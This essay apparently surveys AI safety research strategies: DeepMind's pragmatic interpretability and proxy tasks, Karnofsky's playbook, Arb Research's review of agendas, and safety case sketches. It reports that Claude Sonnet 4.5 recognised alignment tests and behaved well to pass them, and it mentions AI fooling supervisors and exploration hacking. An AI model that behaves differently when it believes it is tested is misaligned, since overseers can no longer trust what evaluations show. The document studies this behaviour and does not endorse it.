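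*Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) describes how Duleba started full-time research with him on natural abstractions in January. She spent the first months mostly studying, and says a few hours of his explanations give her about a week's material.

### Stated goals and stand-in tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, abandoned the similarly ambitious aim of reverse-engineering models almost completely. In December 2025, it announced a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Each project now has a "North Star" (a stepping stone towards AGI going well) and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. One such task is to discover a goal that researchers have hidden in a model.

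The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make people believe they had got closer to the North Star. Its own research on sparse autoencoders had failed this test. These tools split a model's internal activity into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. The team spent much of 2024 on them and often measured how accurately the features could reconstruct the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be for the tools to be useful.

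The researchers learned much more when they tried to use the features for a task. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They now recommend trying the simplest method first and developing a new one only if it fails.

Their main example of success comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple technique worked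 better than more complex ones.

The team's approach worked well here because the goal was close and the result was measurable. Finding a good proxy task is harder for a system that doesn't exist yet, a difficulty that also came up in the safety case sketch.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that thinking about impact can steer researchers away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would have an impact within ten years. He argued that the route to impact is nearly impossible to describe in advance for the biggest breakthroughs. He added that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements, though he thought other parts of the field were worse in this respect than this team.

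One commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can reduce the risk substantially without understanding intelligence from first principles. Another pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI research that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, but the field had put this aside to pursue measurable results.

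Newton and Darwin were also chosen because they succeeded. Many other people followed their curiosity and found nothing important, so the two examples can't show how often the strategy works. Ngo's argument is strongest when a field lacks the concepts to define a sensible proxy task. Lehman and Stanley's robots did badly for a related reason, since the best route initially led away from the exit.

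The team does leave room for curiosity. It recommends that researchers explore for a limited time, then use a proxy task to check whether their findings matter. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how long they should explore before they have to show a result. A limit of a few months would suit a study of one model's behaviour much better than a search for a new theory of intelligence.

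*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that the measurements will crowd out understanding. Interpretability takes extra effort, but its results have to compete with those of simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they explain anything. That would be a real loss if understanding today's models would help with later ones. But the team had found that it could spend a long time improving a measure of understanding without understanding much more.

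### Karnofsky's playbook

In 2023 Karnofsky suggested thinking of a playbook instead of a plan. A plan, as he used the word, suits a situation where failure is the default and several specific things must all go right. He didn't think AI risk was like that. He proposed four kinds of work that would help even if people neglected the others:

- alignment research
- standards for AI companies, with monitoring
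- a successful AI company that is careful
- security against theft

He expected a small success in any of them to help a little. In most of them, a very large success could put the world in a good position even if the rest were going badly. For example, a cheap alignment technique that worked on much more capable systems would do this. Security was the main exception, because preventing the theft of an AI doesn't make it safe.

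Karnofsky therefore considered personal fit a reasonable way for most people to choose among the four. Suppose an engineer would achieve three times as much in security as in standards. The engineer should choose standards only if the same amount of progress there would be more than three times as valuable. Most people can't estimate those values that precisely, but they often know what they are good at.

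The argument is weaker if success needs several things at once. One kind of work may then be worth almost nothing until someone else has done another, even if the researcher doing it is well suited to it. For example, good safety standards won't help much if a thief can take the model and ignore them.

Of the moves that might be useful by themselves, a careful AI company is the least convincing. Karnofsky said it had the greatest possible downside of the options, because the company could speed up a race or turn out not to be careful. He also disclosed that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in it and in OpenAI.

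Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's published approach to alignment, but they strongly supported the decision to publish it and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. They wanted something closer to a plan, and would have accepted one with branches for the main uncertainties. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed public alignment agendas for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none for OpenAI.

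The playbook's rule for responding to evidence is to try several things and do more of what works, but it doesn't specify when to give up on one of them. *Have we already lost?* (2026) answers no, but says the situation looks much worse than in 2024, partly because of what has happened to governance and policy plans. Someone following the playbook could respond either by moving to security research or by trying harder on standards.

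### How research agendas describe their route

The Arb Research survey covers around 70 research agendas and about 800 papers, posts and other links from the year to 30 November 2025. Most entries include a "theory of change" explaining how the work is supposed to help, and there are 67 of these in total. The table sorts them by where the explanation stops, with some judgement in borderline cases.

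| Where the explanation stops | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome for humanity or the whole transition | 3 | People keep a share of the future because AI settles for "good enough" |
| A safe design or training method for very capable AI | About 10 | An AI that keeps its goals when it modifies itself |
| A tool, a measurement or better understanding | About 53 | A detector for deception |
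| A list of assumptions, with no steps | 1 | Adjusting models' behaviour through repeated training |

Roughly one agenda in twenty states a route to an end state. The entry with no steps describes the most common approach in industry. Arb estimates that this approach occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. It assumes, among other things, that AI won't easily learn to deceive people without practice and that alignment is easier than the dangerous capabilities.

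The count doesn't show that researchers lack longer plans. Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry, and a summary of a few lines has little room to describe the end of the transition. The survey also leaves out policy, strategy and security, where many of the later steps belong. It also contains some errors. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), researchers whose work was listed in one entry reported that three of the titles attributed to them, and a critique of their work, appeared to be invented.

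A partial explanation is often enough for a small project. Someone building a deception detector can reasonably leave it to others to decide how companies should use it. The danger is that everyone does this. If 53 groups build tools and nobody works out who will use them, the full list of agendas may look impressive even though it lacks an essential step.

Researchers can look for such steps with little effort in Arb's data. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) website matches agendas to 13 problems from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad. Twenty-nine agendas address the problem that goals may not carry over correctly to new situations, and 26 address a superintelligence's ability to fool its supervisors. Only three address the possibility that someone else releases an unsafe superintelligence first. None addresses the problem that a plan that could prevent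 catastrophe might be too complex for people to understand.

This amounts to checking whether anyone is working on each problem. It doesn't require a story of how the transition succeeds, but it does require a good list of problems. The low numbers may partly reflect the survey's scope, since governments would do much of the work of stopping an unsafe release. The zero may also mean that most researchers don't expect to need such a complex plan.

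### Gaps, costs and changes of direction

All four approaches have exposed gaps, but of different kinds. None has a published budget, so the costs below are only rough indications.

| Approach | A gap it exposed | Cost | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case sketch | No guarantee against exploration hacking | A technical paper by four people | Replace a weak claim or method and keep the rest |
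| Shared bottlenecks | No reliable way to tell which parts of a model are concepts | Short plans, then years on one problem | The goal changed in 2022, but the research barely did |
| Proxy tasks | Better autoencoder scores did not bring better tools | A test for each project | The team gave up its main aim |
| Playbook | Too little attention to standards and security | One essay | Do more of what works |

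Writing a safety case sketch is the most systematic way to find missing steps, because each claim needs support. The sketch is also the closest of the four to a complete story, but it covers only a narrow situation. A full scenario can include rivals and deadlines, although *AI 2040* still left out how alignment gets solved.

Proxy tasks have the best record of changing people's minds. After seeing measurable results, Google DeepMind's researchers gave up work in which they had invested heavily. They had also stated what they expected the tools to do, which made the failure hard to ignore. Researchers taking the other approaches could set similar tests. Wentworth could name a result that would make him doubt that abstraction is the bottleneck, and the institute could set a date by which debate has to work in practice.

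No study has compared the research that these approaches produce. The researchers chose their own methods, so even a large difference in results might come from the people, their funding or the problems they picked. Wentworth's problem could take a decade to produce a result, while a team with a good proxy task may have one by the end of the month, so a comparison after two years would strongly favour the team.
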